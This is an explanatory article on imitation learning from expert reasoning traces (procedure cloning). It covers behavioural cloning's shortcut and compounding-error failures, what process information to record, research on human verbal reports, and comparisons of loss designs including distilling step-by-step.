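# Chain-of-thought imitation: training a learner on an expert's reasoning as well as its actions

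## Imitation learning from actions alone, and what it discards

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recorded examples of an expert doing it. The expert may be a person, a hand-written program or another trained model. The approach suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, a person can show a good grasp much more easily than they can write a formula that scores one. Imitation learning dates to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964 and is still heavily used. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes modern large-scale robotic control as based mainly on it.

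In ordinary imitation learning, the learner gets a list of situations and what the expert did in each, but not how the expert arrived at that choice. Chain-of-thought imitation also trains the learner on the expert's reasoning. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) formulated the idea in general terms under that name in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, and one of their test problems is simple enough to introduce the basic vocabulary.

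### A robot in a maze

A robot in a grid maze has to reach a goal cell. The *state* is all the information the robot has at one moment, which here is a picture of the maze with the walls, the goal and the robot's position marked in separate layers. The *action* is a move up, down, left or right. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each action in every state. The *expert* is the agent whose behaviour the learner should copy, and a *demonstration* is a recorded example of the expert acting.

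The expert in this maze is a program that runs breadth-first search. Starting from the robot's cell, the program marks every cell one step away, then every cell two steps away, and so on, recording the move that first reached each cell. When it reaches the goal, it traces the recorded moves back to the robot. This gives a shortest path, and its first move is the expert's action, say "right".

In ordinary imitation learning, a demonstration stores only the picture of the maze and the move the expert program chose, such as "right". The move is one of four, so it carries at most two bits of information. To choose it on a 16-by-16 grid, the program may have marked a large share of the 256 cells, each with the move that reached it. Ordinary imitation learning discards these marks, which show which corridors were dead ends and why "left" would have been wrong.

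### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to learn from such a record is *behavioural cloning*, which treats imitation as supervised learning from states to actions. Given n recorded pairs of a state s and an expert action a, the learner looks for the policy π that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The quantity inside the sum is small when the policy gives high probability to the expert's move. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over the four moves has a loss of about 1.39 at every state. One that puts 0.9 on the expert's move has a loss of about 0.11, and one that puts only 0.01 there has a loss of about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The loss depends only on the probability given to the expert's move, so a policy gets no credit for reaching the goal or for choosing a move for a good reason.

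Robots with continuous motions often need a different loss. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), covers regression losses and the generative objectives now common for robot arms. It notes that they share a weakness with the formula above, because training covers only the states in the demonstrations and the policy's own mistakes can lead it to other states.

### Many rules fit the same actions

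Suppose the training set consists of forty mazes. A policy that finds a shortest path can fit it perfectly, and so can a lookup table that matches the picture against the forty stored ones and returns the stored move. If the goals all happened to lie near the same corner, a policy that heads for that corner may fit most of the pairs too. The loss depends only on the probabilities a policy gives to the recorded moves, so it is the same for path-finding and the lookup table.

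This is why a high training score is poor evidence of how a learner will do on new problems. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, cloned networks solved close to 100% of their training mazes but none of the new ones on the larger 32-by-32 grid. The networks had plenty of capacity, but they had learned something that worked only for the training mazes.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a real case of an agent heading for a corner. The experimenters trained the agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. It had learned from rewards rather than by copying an expert, but its training mazes had the same ambiguity.

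The best-known example in behavioral cloning comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two networks that learn to drive from a human's actions. One receives an image showing the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road. When the driver brakes for a pedestrian, a light comes on in the dashboard, and the first network learns to brake in response to the light instead of the pedestrian.

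Testing on held-out demonstrations does not catch this, because the light and the brake occur together there too. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a network drove a car in a video game. Giving the network the car's past positions reduced its error in predicting held-out expert actions from 0.989 to 0.834, but its collision figure when driving rose from 3.38 to 6.49.

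Recent robot policies fail in much the same way. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which the leading policies, which take in camera images and a written instruction, succeed more than 90% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found that the test tasks were the training tasks with barely visible shifts in the starting positions. When they removed the target bottle, the arm still reached for the place where it had stood. When they replaced the instruction with a string such as "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement as before. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports that π0, one of the best-known of these policies, has an average success rate of 92.3% on the original tasks, but 0.0% both when objects change position and when the task changes. π0 also averages 90.5% under reworded instructions, but that isn't good evidence of robustness,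 because a policy replaying a stored movement doesn't need the instruction.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, put the cause in formal terms. Call the factors that ought to determine the action u (the instruction, the position of the object) and the factors that ought not to v (the camera angle, the background). A shortcut becomes available whenever u and v are not independent in the training data, because v then predicts the action as well. For a dataset made of two collections that have no values of u or v in common, they derive the strength of the association, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

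$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where C adds up the variety (the entropy, in bits) of u and of v inside each collection. With no variety inside the collections, C is 0 and the association is perfect: the camera angle alone gives away the task. They also produced the effect on a real robot. They trained π0 further on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a second instruction filmed from another, then gave the second instruction from the first viewpoint. The robot carried out the first instruction.

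The formula also suggests a remedy that doesn't involve reasoning, which is to use more varied data. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, observe that LIBERO demonstrates each task 50 times in almost the same layout, so a policy has no need to learn to distinguish an object's identity from its position. They generated about 132,600 rearranged demonstrations and gave the policy an explicit list of object positions. Its average success on moved objects and changed tasks was 0.55, while six earlier models had scored between 0.00 and 0.11. Part of that gap comes from the instruction text the evaluators supplied. On the changed tasks, the strongest earlier model rises from 0.01 to 0.26 when given the same text as the new one. The improvement is still large, so a fair test of recorded reasoning is whether it helps enough, compared with simply varying the scenes, to justify the extra effort.

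### Errors that accumulate

A cloned policy can also fail in a maze it has trained on. Suppose the robot takes one wrong turn into a dead-end corridor. The expert never enters dead ends, so unless a demonstration happened to start in that corridor, the training set has no example of what to do there. This makes a second mistake more likely than the first was.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much a policy's mistakes can compound. If the policy errs with probability ε in the kind of states the expert visits, then over a task of T steps its chance of leaving the expert's route at some point is at most about Tε. After that it may err at every remaining step, and there can be up to T of these, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. For a 50-step maze and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 2.5 mistakes per run, compared with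 0.05 if errors did not lead to further errors.

The standard fix is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The trainer runs the learner's policy, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, adds those answers to the data and trains again. The extra cost then grows in proportion to uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong move can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. In a grid maze where each move adds one to the total, u is at most 2, because the expert can undo a wrong step by taking one step back. The method requires an expert who stays available during training.

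Later theory has made the worst case look milder for problems like the maze. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss given above. For a deterministic expert and a learner that uses one policy at every step, they showed that the shortfall against the expert grows only linearly with the length of the task. It is at most on the order of H log|Π| / n, where H is the number of steps, n is the number of expert trajectories and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could have chosen, which must include the expert's own. The problem of many rules returns in the term log|Π|, because the learner needs more demonstrations to exclude the wrong policies when there are more candidates. For a large neural network trained on only forty mazes, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything about the shortfall.

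Imitation is harder for robot arms, whose actions are continuous, than for robots in mazes. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions, a smooth and deterministic imitator can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. One way they identify to avoid this is to use policies that commit to several actions at a time. This fits an experiment by Park and Levine, who gave their policies unlimited fresh demonstrations of two simulated tasks. Policies that output one action at a time almost completely failed, while those that output 25 at once did well. Park and Levine consider it unsettled whether accumulating errors, the obvious explanation, caused the difference, because other researchers have matched the performance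 of the longer sequences with a policy that still chooses an action at every step.

These two kinds of failure are distinct, though easily confused. A lookup table fails on its first move in a new maze, before any error can accumulate, and using DAgger on the old mazes would only add more pictures of those mazes. But the two do interact. De Haan and colleagues argue that failures usually attributed to drift often come from a policy that has learned to rely on the wrong cause, and that drift exposes this mistake.

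### Three things "more efficient" can mean

A claim that some form of imitation is "more efficient" may refer to several different gains. Gao and colleagues use the word to cover time, data, computation, energy and human effort. For recorded reasoning, three gains need to be measured separately.

The first is *sample efficiency*, which means needing fewer demonstrations to reach a given level of performance. The number of demonstrations is the n in Foster and colleagues' bound. Sample efficiency matters most when each demonstration takes a person's time.

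A learner can train on the same demonstrations many times, so needing fewer training steps doesn't mean it needs fewer demonstrations. Park and Levine found that, with the same data, performance on two simulated tasks was substantially higher at the end of training than when validation loss was lowest. In another comparison, a policy trained on 10,000 demonstrations slightly outperformed one trained on 50,000 from the same source. They don't have an explanation for this.

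Another measure is performance on unseen configurations, such as new maze layouts, with the training data held fixed. Improving it can reduce the saving in steps. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that the gap between training and test levels of two video games narrowed as the number of training levels grew, but that training then took more steps. Even a large number of training levels doesn't always close the gap. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents trained on 20,000 random mazes still did markedly worse on new ones. Both studies used agents that learn from rewards, so their numbers don't carry over to cloning.

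### Keeping the computation

In navigation, robot manipulation and strategy games, the expert is often a planner, a search algorithm or a script. Its intermediate results already exist, but the usual practice is to delete them. Yang and colleagues propose keeping the computation that produced each action and training on it, a method they call *procedure cloning*. Each training example contains the state, the sequence of intermediate results, and the action. The learner trains to produce the sequence and then the action that follows from it. In the maze, the sequence is a series of snapshots of the search marks as they spread outwards and then trace the path back. For other experts, it could be the rules that fired, the steps of a program or a person's spoken explanation.

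Training on the expert's reasoning as well as its actions should help because fewer rules fit both. A rule such as "head for the upper right corner" may reproduce the move "right", but it does not reproduce the order in which a search spreads through the corridors. Some wrong rules could still fit, since a large enough network could memorise the snapshots of the search along with the moves, so experiments are needed to determine whether the added record helps.

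The proposal makes the intermediate results available only in training, so at test time the policy must work from the state alone. This restriction matters when the expert relies on things the learner won't have, such as a simulator or a hand-annotated map, though it can seem pointless in the toy maze, where anyone with a picture of the walls could run the search directly. In one of the robot tasks, two arms sweep a pile of particles into bowls. The scripted expert reads the exact positions of the objects from the simulator, while the learner gets only camera images and the positions of its own arms, and must infer any intermediate steps it uses from those.

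## Choosing what to record from the expert

An expert does more computation than is worth storing, so the trainer has to decide how much to record. To choose one move on a 16-by-16 grid, the maze program may check a thousand neighbouring cells, and most of those checks find a wall or a cell it has already marked. Yang and colleagues divide the expert's computation into a series of steps and save its state between them. A step can be as large as a whole function or as small as one pass through a loop.

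*Process information* is anything the trainer records about how the expert reached its action. A *trace* is process information recorded as an ordered sequence of intermediate steps. A *rationale* is an explanation that someone writes for an action already chosen, and it may not describe what produced the action. Traces and rationales can look the same, so a trainer can easily collect one and mistake it for the other.

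### Rules, searches, stages and explanations

Yang and colleagues name four forms that an expert's reasoning can take, and the simplest is a scripted rule such as "if close to enemy then fire". The trainer records which rule applied and the values it tested, for example an enemy two cells away and a threshold of three. From the actions alone, a learner sees only that the expert fired in some frames and not in others, and anything that differed between those frames could be the reason. The log shows that the reason was distance. Recording this takes a line or two of code. But a log of only the rules that applied is incomplete, because if the script first checks whether it has ammunition, the decision to fire depends on that check too. Logging every test, including those that failed, captures these other conditions.

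When the expert is a search algorithm, the record is the part of the problem it explored, in order. Yang and colleagues' training examples record breadth-first search as a series of maze snapshots. This record is complete, because each snapshot follows from the one before and the last one determines the action. It is also long, since a 20-round search on a 16-by-16 grid produces 5,120 cell entries to explain one choice among four moves.

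Larger searches are harder to capture. For a set of small arcade-style games, Yang and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search as the expert. It plays out many simulated futures from the current position and gradually concentrates on the moves that have done well. Each simulation has several phases and changes the tree, so they kept only the best sequence of moves in the final tree and a picture of the game at the end of that sequence. This record shows where the chosen move leads, but not why the other moves were worse, because it omits the branches that the search tried and dropped.

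For a multi-step algorithm, such as "first move to objects then sweep", it is useful to record the current stage and the quantities it works with. The script that sweeps particles into bowls moves first to the centre of the pile and then to a bowl, and Yang and colleagues recorded the coordinates of the current target. The recorded target distinguishes moving to the pile from carrying particles away from it, even though the arms may be in almost the same place in both camera images. It adds only one point in space to an action that already has 12 numbers. The record omits how the script computed the target from the objects' positions.

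Yang and colleagues also suggest asking human demonstrators to explain the thinking behind their decisions, although all the experts in their experiments were programs. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) propose a cheaper source of human reasoning, online videos of people talking while they play a game or do a task. Millions of hours exist, but the speech may include remarks unrelated to the task, such as "please subscribe to my channel". Hu and Clune suggest filtering these out with simple word rules or a language model.

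For their own experiments, Hu and Clune used a hand-coded program that solves tasks in a simulated grid of rooms. They used fixed rules to translate its internal states into English sentences such as "open red door to explore". These sentences read like a person's thoughts but are a program's trace. The translation rules determine how complete they are, whereas nobody knows how much is missing from real speech.

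### Other signals richer than an action

Some records add detail about the expert's choice without showing how the expert made it. One is the expert's *probability for each action*. Suppose two routes through the maze are equally short, one starting with "right" and the other with "up". A demonstration that stores only "right" makes "up" look like a mistake, while probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 show that both are fine. Another is the *value* of each action, which in the maze could be the number of moves still needed afterwards. If the goal is 12 moves away, going right might leave 11 and going left 13. The values show how bad each mistake would be.

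Both records add detail about the result but not about the process. Neither contains anything about corridors or dead ends, and a lookup table could store four numbers per maze as easily as one move. The exception is an expert that estimates the value of every move and takes the best, because those values are the last step of its process. The breadth-first program never computes a value for "left", so getting one would require another search.

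*Gaze* is part of the process, because a person looks before acting. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, list eye movements among the ways to observe the stages between a problem and its answer. A recording that shows a driver looking at the pedestrian rather than the dashboard would count against the theory that the light caused the braking. But gaze shows only which information was available to the driver's eyes, not whether or how the driver used it.

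*Subgoals* can be part of the expert's process or only a description of its behaviour. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot crosses a maze by choosing a nearby waypoint and then moving its legs to reach it. The waypoint is part of the process because the leg movements depend on it. If an annotator later divides a recording into stages such as "reached the door", the labels describe the behaviour and may not match any goal the expert had. Asking the expert doesn't fully settle this. Ericsson and Simon point out that a "yes" to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" is weak evidence, because a person can say yes without remembering anything. The evidence is stronger if the person names X when asked which subgoals they used, and stronger still if they mention X unprompted while working.

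| Record | What it adds to the action | What it often omits | Process or result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that fired | The condition behind the action | Rules tested and rejected | Process |
| Search marks or tree | The alternatives explored | Dropped branches, in large searches | Process |
| Stages of an algorithm | The current stage and target | How the script computed the target | Process |
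| Speech while acting | Plans and intermediate results | Automatic or unnoticed steps | Process, in part |
| Action probabilities | Other acceptable actions | How the expert compared them | Usually result |
| Action values | The cost of each mistake | Where the estimates came from | Result, unless the expert chooses by value |
| Gaze | The information in view | What the person did with it | Process |
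| Subgoals | Where the next few actions lead | Why the expert chose them | Process if set before acting |

### Cases near the boundary

A step belongs to the process if the expert's action depended on it. When the expert is a program, the trainer can test this by changing an intermediate value, running the rest of the program and checking whether the action changes. In the maze program, changing the search marks along the chosen corridor may send the robot a different way, while changing a comment in the log file doesn't affect its movement.

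A comment written after a move is the clearest example of a rationale. A chess player might move a knight within a second and later write that the move controls the centre. The comment may be true, and may even be what the player was thinking. But the player already knew the move when writing it, and could have justified a blunder too, so a good fit between comment and move is poor evidence that the comment describes how the player chose. Such comments can still be useful in training, for instance in an *auxiliary task*, where the learner predicts the comment alongside the action but the action doesn't depend on that prediction.

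The final visit counts of a Monte Carlo tree search are a less clear case. Suppose that out of 100 simulations, 62 began with "right", 30 with "up" and 8 with "left". Many programs of this kind play the move with the highest count, so the action depends directly on the counts and they pass the test. But the counts are only the last step of the search, so they contain little information about the earlier steps. For a learner, producing the counts from a picture of the game is almost as large a step as producing the move. A record that passes the test is part of the process, but the trainer must also check that the steps are small enough to learn.

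A textbook solution proceeds in small steps, each following from the one before, but it omits the search for those steps. The author may have tried three substitutions that failed before finding the printed one, and a student who sees only that one doesn't learn how to recognise a failing attempt or what to do next. The learner in the maze has the same problem when the expert never enters a dead end. The record that Yang and colleagues kept from tree search is like a textbook solution in this respect, because it contains one successful line of play. They also presented it to the learner in reverse, from the final picture back to the first move, rather than in the order the search found it.

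Researchers can record a person's false starts. Ericsson and Simon describe a study in which Newell and Simon compared seven people who talked aloud while looking for proofs in logic with 64 who worked silently on the same problems. The records covered every step people tried, including those that led nowhere. The two groups made much the same attempts in about the same proportions, and found proofs about as often.

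### Can people report how they decided?

A trainer can't change one of a human expert's thoughts and rerun the rest, so the value of the expert's explanation depends on how well people can report their own thinking, which psychologists have debated for decades.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against such reports. In one study, passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

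They also retell a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third said afterwards that the swinging cord had helped. Some people had first seen a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had found to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played a part.

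Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions from a theory about what usually causes such behaviour, rather than from memory of what happened. In a supporting experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application in which the experimenters had varied five facts, such as the applicant's looks and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. They rated the applicant and then said how much each fact had influenced them. These reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects for ratings of intelligence, but −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Other people, who had read no application and guessed how such facts would affect them, gave almost the same answers (correlations of 0.77 to 0.99).

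Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report should count as evidence of self-knowledge only when it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Trainers can use the same standard. If a stranger who sees the situation and the action would write the same explanation as the expert, the trainer gains nothing by getting it from the expert.

Their claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. They accept that people know what they are attending to and what they plan, and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. They deny only that this amounts to observing the process itself. That distinction matters a great deal to psychologists, but a trainer who wants to record intermediate results can accept most of the argument and still ask people to talk through their thinking.

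Ericsson and Simon based their reply on this point. In their model, people can report what is in short-term memory, meaning the few items they are attending to. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might report a carried 3, then 315, then 765. Someone adding 3 and 4 can report only 7, because the answer comes straight from long-term memory. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of report. At Level 1, people say aloud words that are already in their minds. At Level 2, they also put images and other non-verbal thoughts into words. At Level 3, they do something extra, such as selecting certain thoughts or giving reasons. They predict that Level 1 will not slow people down or change the course of their thinking. Level 2 may slow people down but should leave the course of their thinking largely unchanged, while Level 3 may change it.

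Much of the evidence they review fits. In a study by Karpf, people who thought aloud took about 50% longer to work out which feature of a pair of letters mattered, but solved as many problems as those who were silent. Gagné and Smith asked people to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Those people needed fewer moves, and later did better on a harder version in which they didn't have to give reasons. This is a problem for imitation, because an expert who must justify every move may be following a different policy from the one the trainer set out to copy, even if it is a better one.

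On this view, the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected come from asking the wrong questions. Their subjects had to explain causes after the event, and sometimes to say why they differed from people in another group whom they had never seen. They could not have answered from memory of their own thinking. This seems right for many of the studies, but the stockings result is still a problem for a trainer. If the shoppers never attended to position, thinking aloud would not have revealed it either, and the record would have left out a cause of the choice.

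Practice creates a similar gap. Ericsson and Simon compare a well-practised skill to a compiled computer program, which runs faster but no longer exposes its intermediate values. A novice may therefore be able to report steps that an expert cannot. Ericsson and Simon cite observations that chess grandmasters tend not to mention information that leads them directly to a move. This is a problem for imitation learning, because the most skilled experts may say the least about how they chose their actions. Recording experts on harder problems may help, since even a strong player has to work through those deliberately.

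A verbal report can also leave out information the person had. Ericsson and Simon describe experiments by Wilson in which people learned a concept, wrote down their rule for it and sorted a set of test items. A week later, they sorted the items again using only their written rules, and so did strangers. The writers' second attempts agreed more closely with the strangers' attempts than with their own first attempts. Agreement was high throughout, so the rules were useful, but the writers had known something that they didn't write down.

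In *The validity of verbal protocols* (1989), Russo, Johnson and Stephens tested predictions from Ericsson and Simon's 1984 book about when thinking aloud changes performance. They had 24 students solve four kinds of problem, either silently or while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between two gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It also lengthened solution times by 7% to 44%. The drop in addition fit Ericsson and Simon's warning that talking could disrupt tasks that fill short-term memory. The change in the gambles was unexpected, because that task met their conditions for safe reporting. Visual pattern puzzles, which seemed more at risk, showed no significant change.

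Reports that students gave just after solving a problem were worse. When students had only their answers in front of them, they made between 25% and 74% fewer statements than students who had thought aloud while working. When they could see the addition problem again, they made 13.3 statements on average, compared with 10.1 for those who had thought aloud. The students who thought aloud may have left out some of the extra steps, but Russo and colleagues suspect that the others were reconstructing their calculations from the problem. If a trainer shows experts a replay and asks what they were thinking, the experts may also reconstruct their reasoning rather than recall it.

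Later evidence mostly favours Ericsson and Simon's distinction. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which simply thinking aloud did not affect performance on average, while asking for explanations improved it. There are exceptions for particular tasks and people. In one study, older adults who thought aloud during a visual reasoning test gained an average of 11 IQ points. It therefore still makes sense to follow Russo and colleagues' advice to have some people do the task silently and compare their accuracy and speed with those of the people who talk.

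People are also better at reporting the reasons for some choices than Nisbett and Wilson's examples suggest. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compares the weight people said they gave to each feature of an option with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the method they had used to choose, two to three times the rate expected by chance. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the typical range for such correlations. These choices were among options with a known list of features, so people did not have to notice an unexpected influence, such as the position of a stocking on a table. Even so, a correlation of 0.57 means the reports account for only about a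 third of the variation in the fitted weights.

A trainer who wants a reasoning trace from a person should ask them to say what they are thinking as they do the task, without asking for reasons. The trace is usually good evidence that the person took the steps it contains, but it may leave out others.

### Two questions to ask before recording

*Did this step help to produce the action?* If the expert is a program, the trainer can change the step and see whether the action changes. If the expert is a person, the best available evidence is that they mentioned the step before acting and that it predicts what they did next. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. A step that fails this test may still be useful as an auxiliary task or a rationale, but the trainer shouldn't expect the learner to learn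 the expert's method from it.

It is better to record steps that the learner could compute from what it sees, since recording steps it cannot work out may do harm. In the maze, the learner could compute the search steps because the picture shows every wall that the search examined. In the sweeping task, the centre of the pile is better to record than the exact object positions, because it is roughly visible in the camera image and the arms head straight for it. In the arcade-style games, the final picture came from a search in a version of the game with no randomness. When the game sometimes repeats a player's last move at random, no learner can know that picture in advance, and it can at most predict a likely one.

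The answer can also depend on the learner's memory. Hu and Clune's learner sees at most a 7-by-7 patch of a 27-by-27 maze. A thought about going back for a key makes sense only if the learner remembers passing the key several rooms ago. A simple check is to give a person exactly what the learner would have at that moment, including any memory of earlier views, and ask them to fill in the missing step.

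## Training the learner to produce the reasoning before the action

In procedure cloning, the learner produces the expert's trace and then predicts the action from it. The main alternative trains the learner to predict the trace and the action as separate outputs. Experiments comparing the two designs have given conflicting results, and writing out the training loss makes the reasons easier to see.

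### A procedure and its trace

Yang and colleagues define a *procedure* as a chain of computations that leads from a state to an action. The first computation, Π₀, turns the state s into a starting point x₀, such as the initial values of a program's variables. Each of the next L computations turns the previous result into a new one, and a final computation turns the last result into an action:

$$x_0 = \Pi_0(s), \qquad x_\ell = \Pi_\ell(x_{\ell-1}) \ \text{ for } \ell = 1,\dots,L, \qquad a \sim \Pi_{L+1}(x_L).$$

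The trace is the sequence of intermediate results, x = (x₀, …, x_L). In the maze, x₀ is the picture and each later element is a snapshot of the search marks. The final computation takes the move from the robot's cell in the last snapshot. A training example is the triple (s, x, a).

In this definition, each intermediate result contains everything the expert needs to finish the job. A recorded trace may contain less. For example, the record kept from tree search omits most of the tree.

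### The procedure cloning loss

Behavioural cloning fits the probability of the action given the state. Procedure cloning fits p(a, x | s), the probability that the learner gives to the expert's whole trace and its action together. By the chain rule of probability, this is a product of simpler parts:

$$p(a, x \mid s) = p(x_0 \mid s)\,\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(x_\ell \mid x_{<\ell}, s)\; p(a \mid x, s),$$

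where x with the subscript "<ℓ" means all the steps before step ℓ. The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, averaged over the training examples:

$$-\log p(x_0 \mid s)\;-\;\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log p(x_\ell \mid x_{<\ell}, s)\;-\;\log p(a \mid x, s).$$

The term for x₀ measures how well the learner translates the state into the expert's starting point. It is zero in the maze, where the state and the starting point are the same picture. The sum adds a loss for each later step, given the correct steps before it. The last term is the behavioural cloning loss, except that the action can depend on the trace as well as the state. Without the trace, only that term remains and the method is ordinary cloning.

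Splitting the loss this way makes each part of the learner's task much simpler. A cloned network must learn the entire search as one function from pictures to moves, whereas each term in the sum covers only one round of the search, in which a cell gets a mark if it is open and next to a marked cell. The trace also supplies more examples, since a 20-round search contains 20 examples of a round, although 20 rounds from one maze are less useful than 20 from different mazes.

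### How much each step can see

In the formula above, every step can depend on the state and on all earlier steps. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, fit this form well. Yang and colleagues also give a shorter form, in which each step depends only on the one before it and the action depends only on the last step:

$$p(a, x \mid s) = p(x_0 \mid s)\,\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(x_\ell \mid x_{\ell-1})\; p(a \mid x_L).$$

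They recommend the shorter form when demonstrations are few and each recorded step contains everything the next one needs. The learner then has fewer inputs that might match the right answer by coincidence. The maze meets both conditions, and they used the same small image-processing network for every round of its search. If the snapshots left out the walls, each step would no longer contain everything the next one needs, because the network could not tell where the search may spread.

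The longer form suits incomplete records. In the arcade-style games, the trace is mostly a list of moves, and the learner can't work out the next move from the word "left" alone. It also needs the rest of the list and the current picture.

The choice also affects how much the action depends on the trace. In the shorter form, the learner can base its action only on the trace. In the longer form, it also sees the state, and the loss does not prevent it from choosing the action from the state alone. It may therefore learn to ignore the trace and use the same shortcuts as in ordinary cloning.

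*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) tests for this in a language model trained on written reasoning about multiple-choice medical questions. It measures the probability the model gave to its eventual choice before writing any reasoning. This averaged 0.75 before training and 0.64 after. The option's lowest probability during the reasoning also fell, from 0.69 to 0.49. So although the trained model usually leaned towards its final answer from the start, it was not simply justifying an option it had already picked.

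### Predicting the trace as a separate task

If the trace is an auxiliary task, the model is

$$p(a, x \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\; p(x \mid s).$$

The two outputs usually share most of a network, so learning to predict the trace can improve the features used to predict the action. But the action no longer depends on the predicted trace. *SCOTT* (2023), which describes a method for training small language models to explain their answers, rejects this design because an explanation that plays no part in the decision may not reflect how the model made it.

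Yang and colleagues point out that this model treats the action and the trace as independent once the state is known, and argue that it fits poorly when the expert computes the action from the trace. But the breadth-first program always produces the same trace and the same move from a given picture, and two fixed outcomes are statistically independent. The separate model can therefore describe this expert perfectly. Its disadvantage is computational, because to choose a move in a new maze, the network must do the work of the whole search in one pass and can't use the search steps its other output produces.

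If the expert makes random choices, the separate model also gets the probabilities of trace-and-move pairs wrong. Suppose the expert picks at random between two equally short routes, and its trace shows the chosen one. Half the time, a separate model that has learned both outputs perfectly will still produce a trace for one route and a move along the other. Either move is fine in this maze, but the trace then doesn't explain the move.

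In Yang and colleagues' experiments, predicting the search marks as an auxiliary task improved on plain cloning in new 16-by-16 mazes but did not help in 32-by-32 mazes, where procedure cloning still succeeded. With the four-legged robot, the auxiliary method did about as well as procedure cloning on the training mazes but worse on new ones, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the gap. However, the procedure cloning network also does more computation for each move, because it runs once for every round of the search, and some of its advantage may come from that.

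### Distilling Step-by-Step and the case for separate tasks

The best-known evidence for separate tasks comes from language models. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, write explanations for four sets of questions. They then trained much smaller models, called T5, on both the answers and the explanations. A short prefix on each question told the small model which of the two to produce. The loss was

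$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}},$$

where λ is the weight on the explanations. At test time, the small model received only the prefix for answers, so it didn't write an explanation at all. The table shows the accuracy (in per cent) of a T5 model with 220 million parameters.

| Training | e-SNLI (inference) | ANLI (harder inference) | CQA (common sense) | SVAMP (arithmetic) |
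|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Explanation, then answer | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Separate tasks | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Training on the explanation and the answer as separate tasks gave the highest accuracy on all four datasets, while putting the explanation first did slightly worse than using no explanations on two of them. Separate tasks also required less data. With 12.5% of the e-SNLI examples, the model beat answers-only training on the full set, and on the other datasets it needed 75%, 25% and 20% fewer examples. Most of the differences in accuracy are small. On SVAMP, the gap between the two ways of using explanations is five of the 200 test problems. Only the ANLI gap is large, at about 60 questions in 1,000.

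This conflicts less with the maze results than it seems to. Human annotators supplied the correct answers and PaLM wrote the explanations, so the explanations did not record the reasoning that produced the answers. A small model that writes its explanation first also bases its answer on any mistakes in that explanation.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested the order more directly. They trained three small language models on three sets of common-sense questions, with explanations from a larger model that already had the correct answer. Explanations helped whether they came before or after the answer, but in all nine comparisons they helped more after it, by 0.6 to 9 percentage points.

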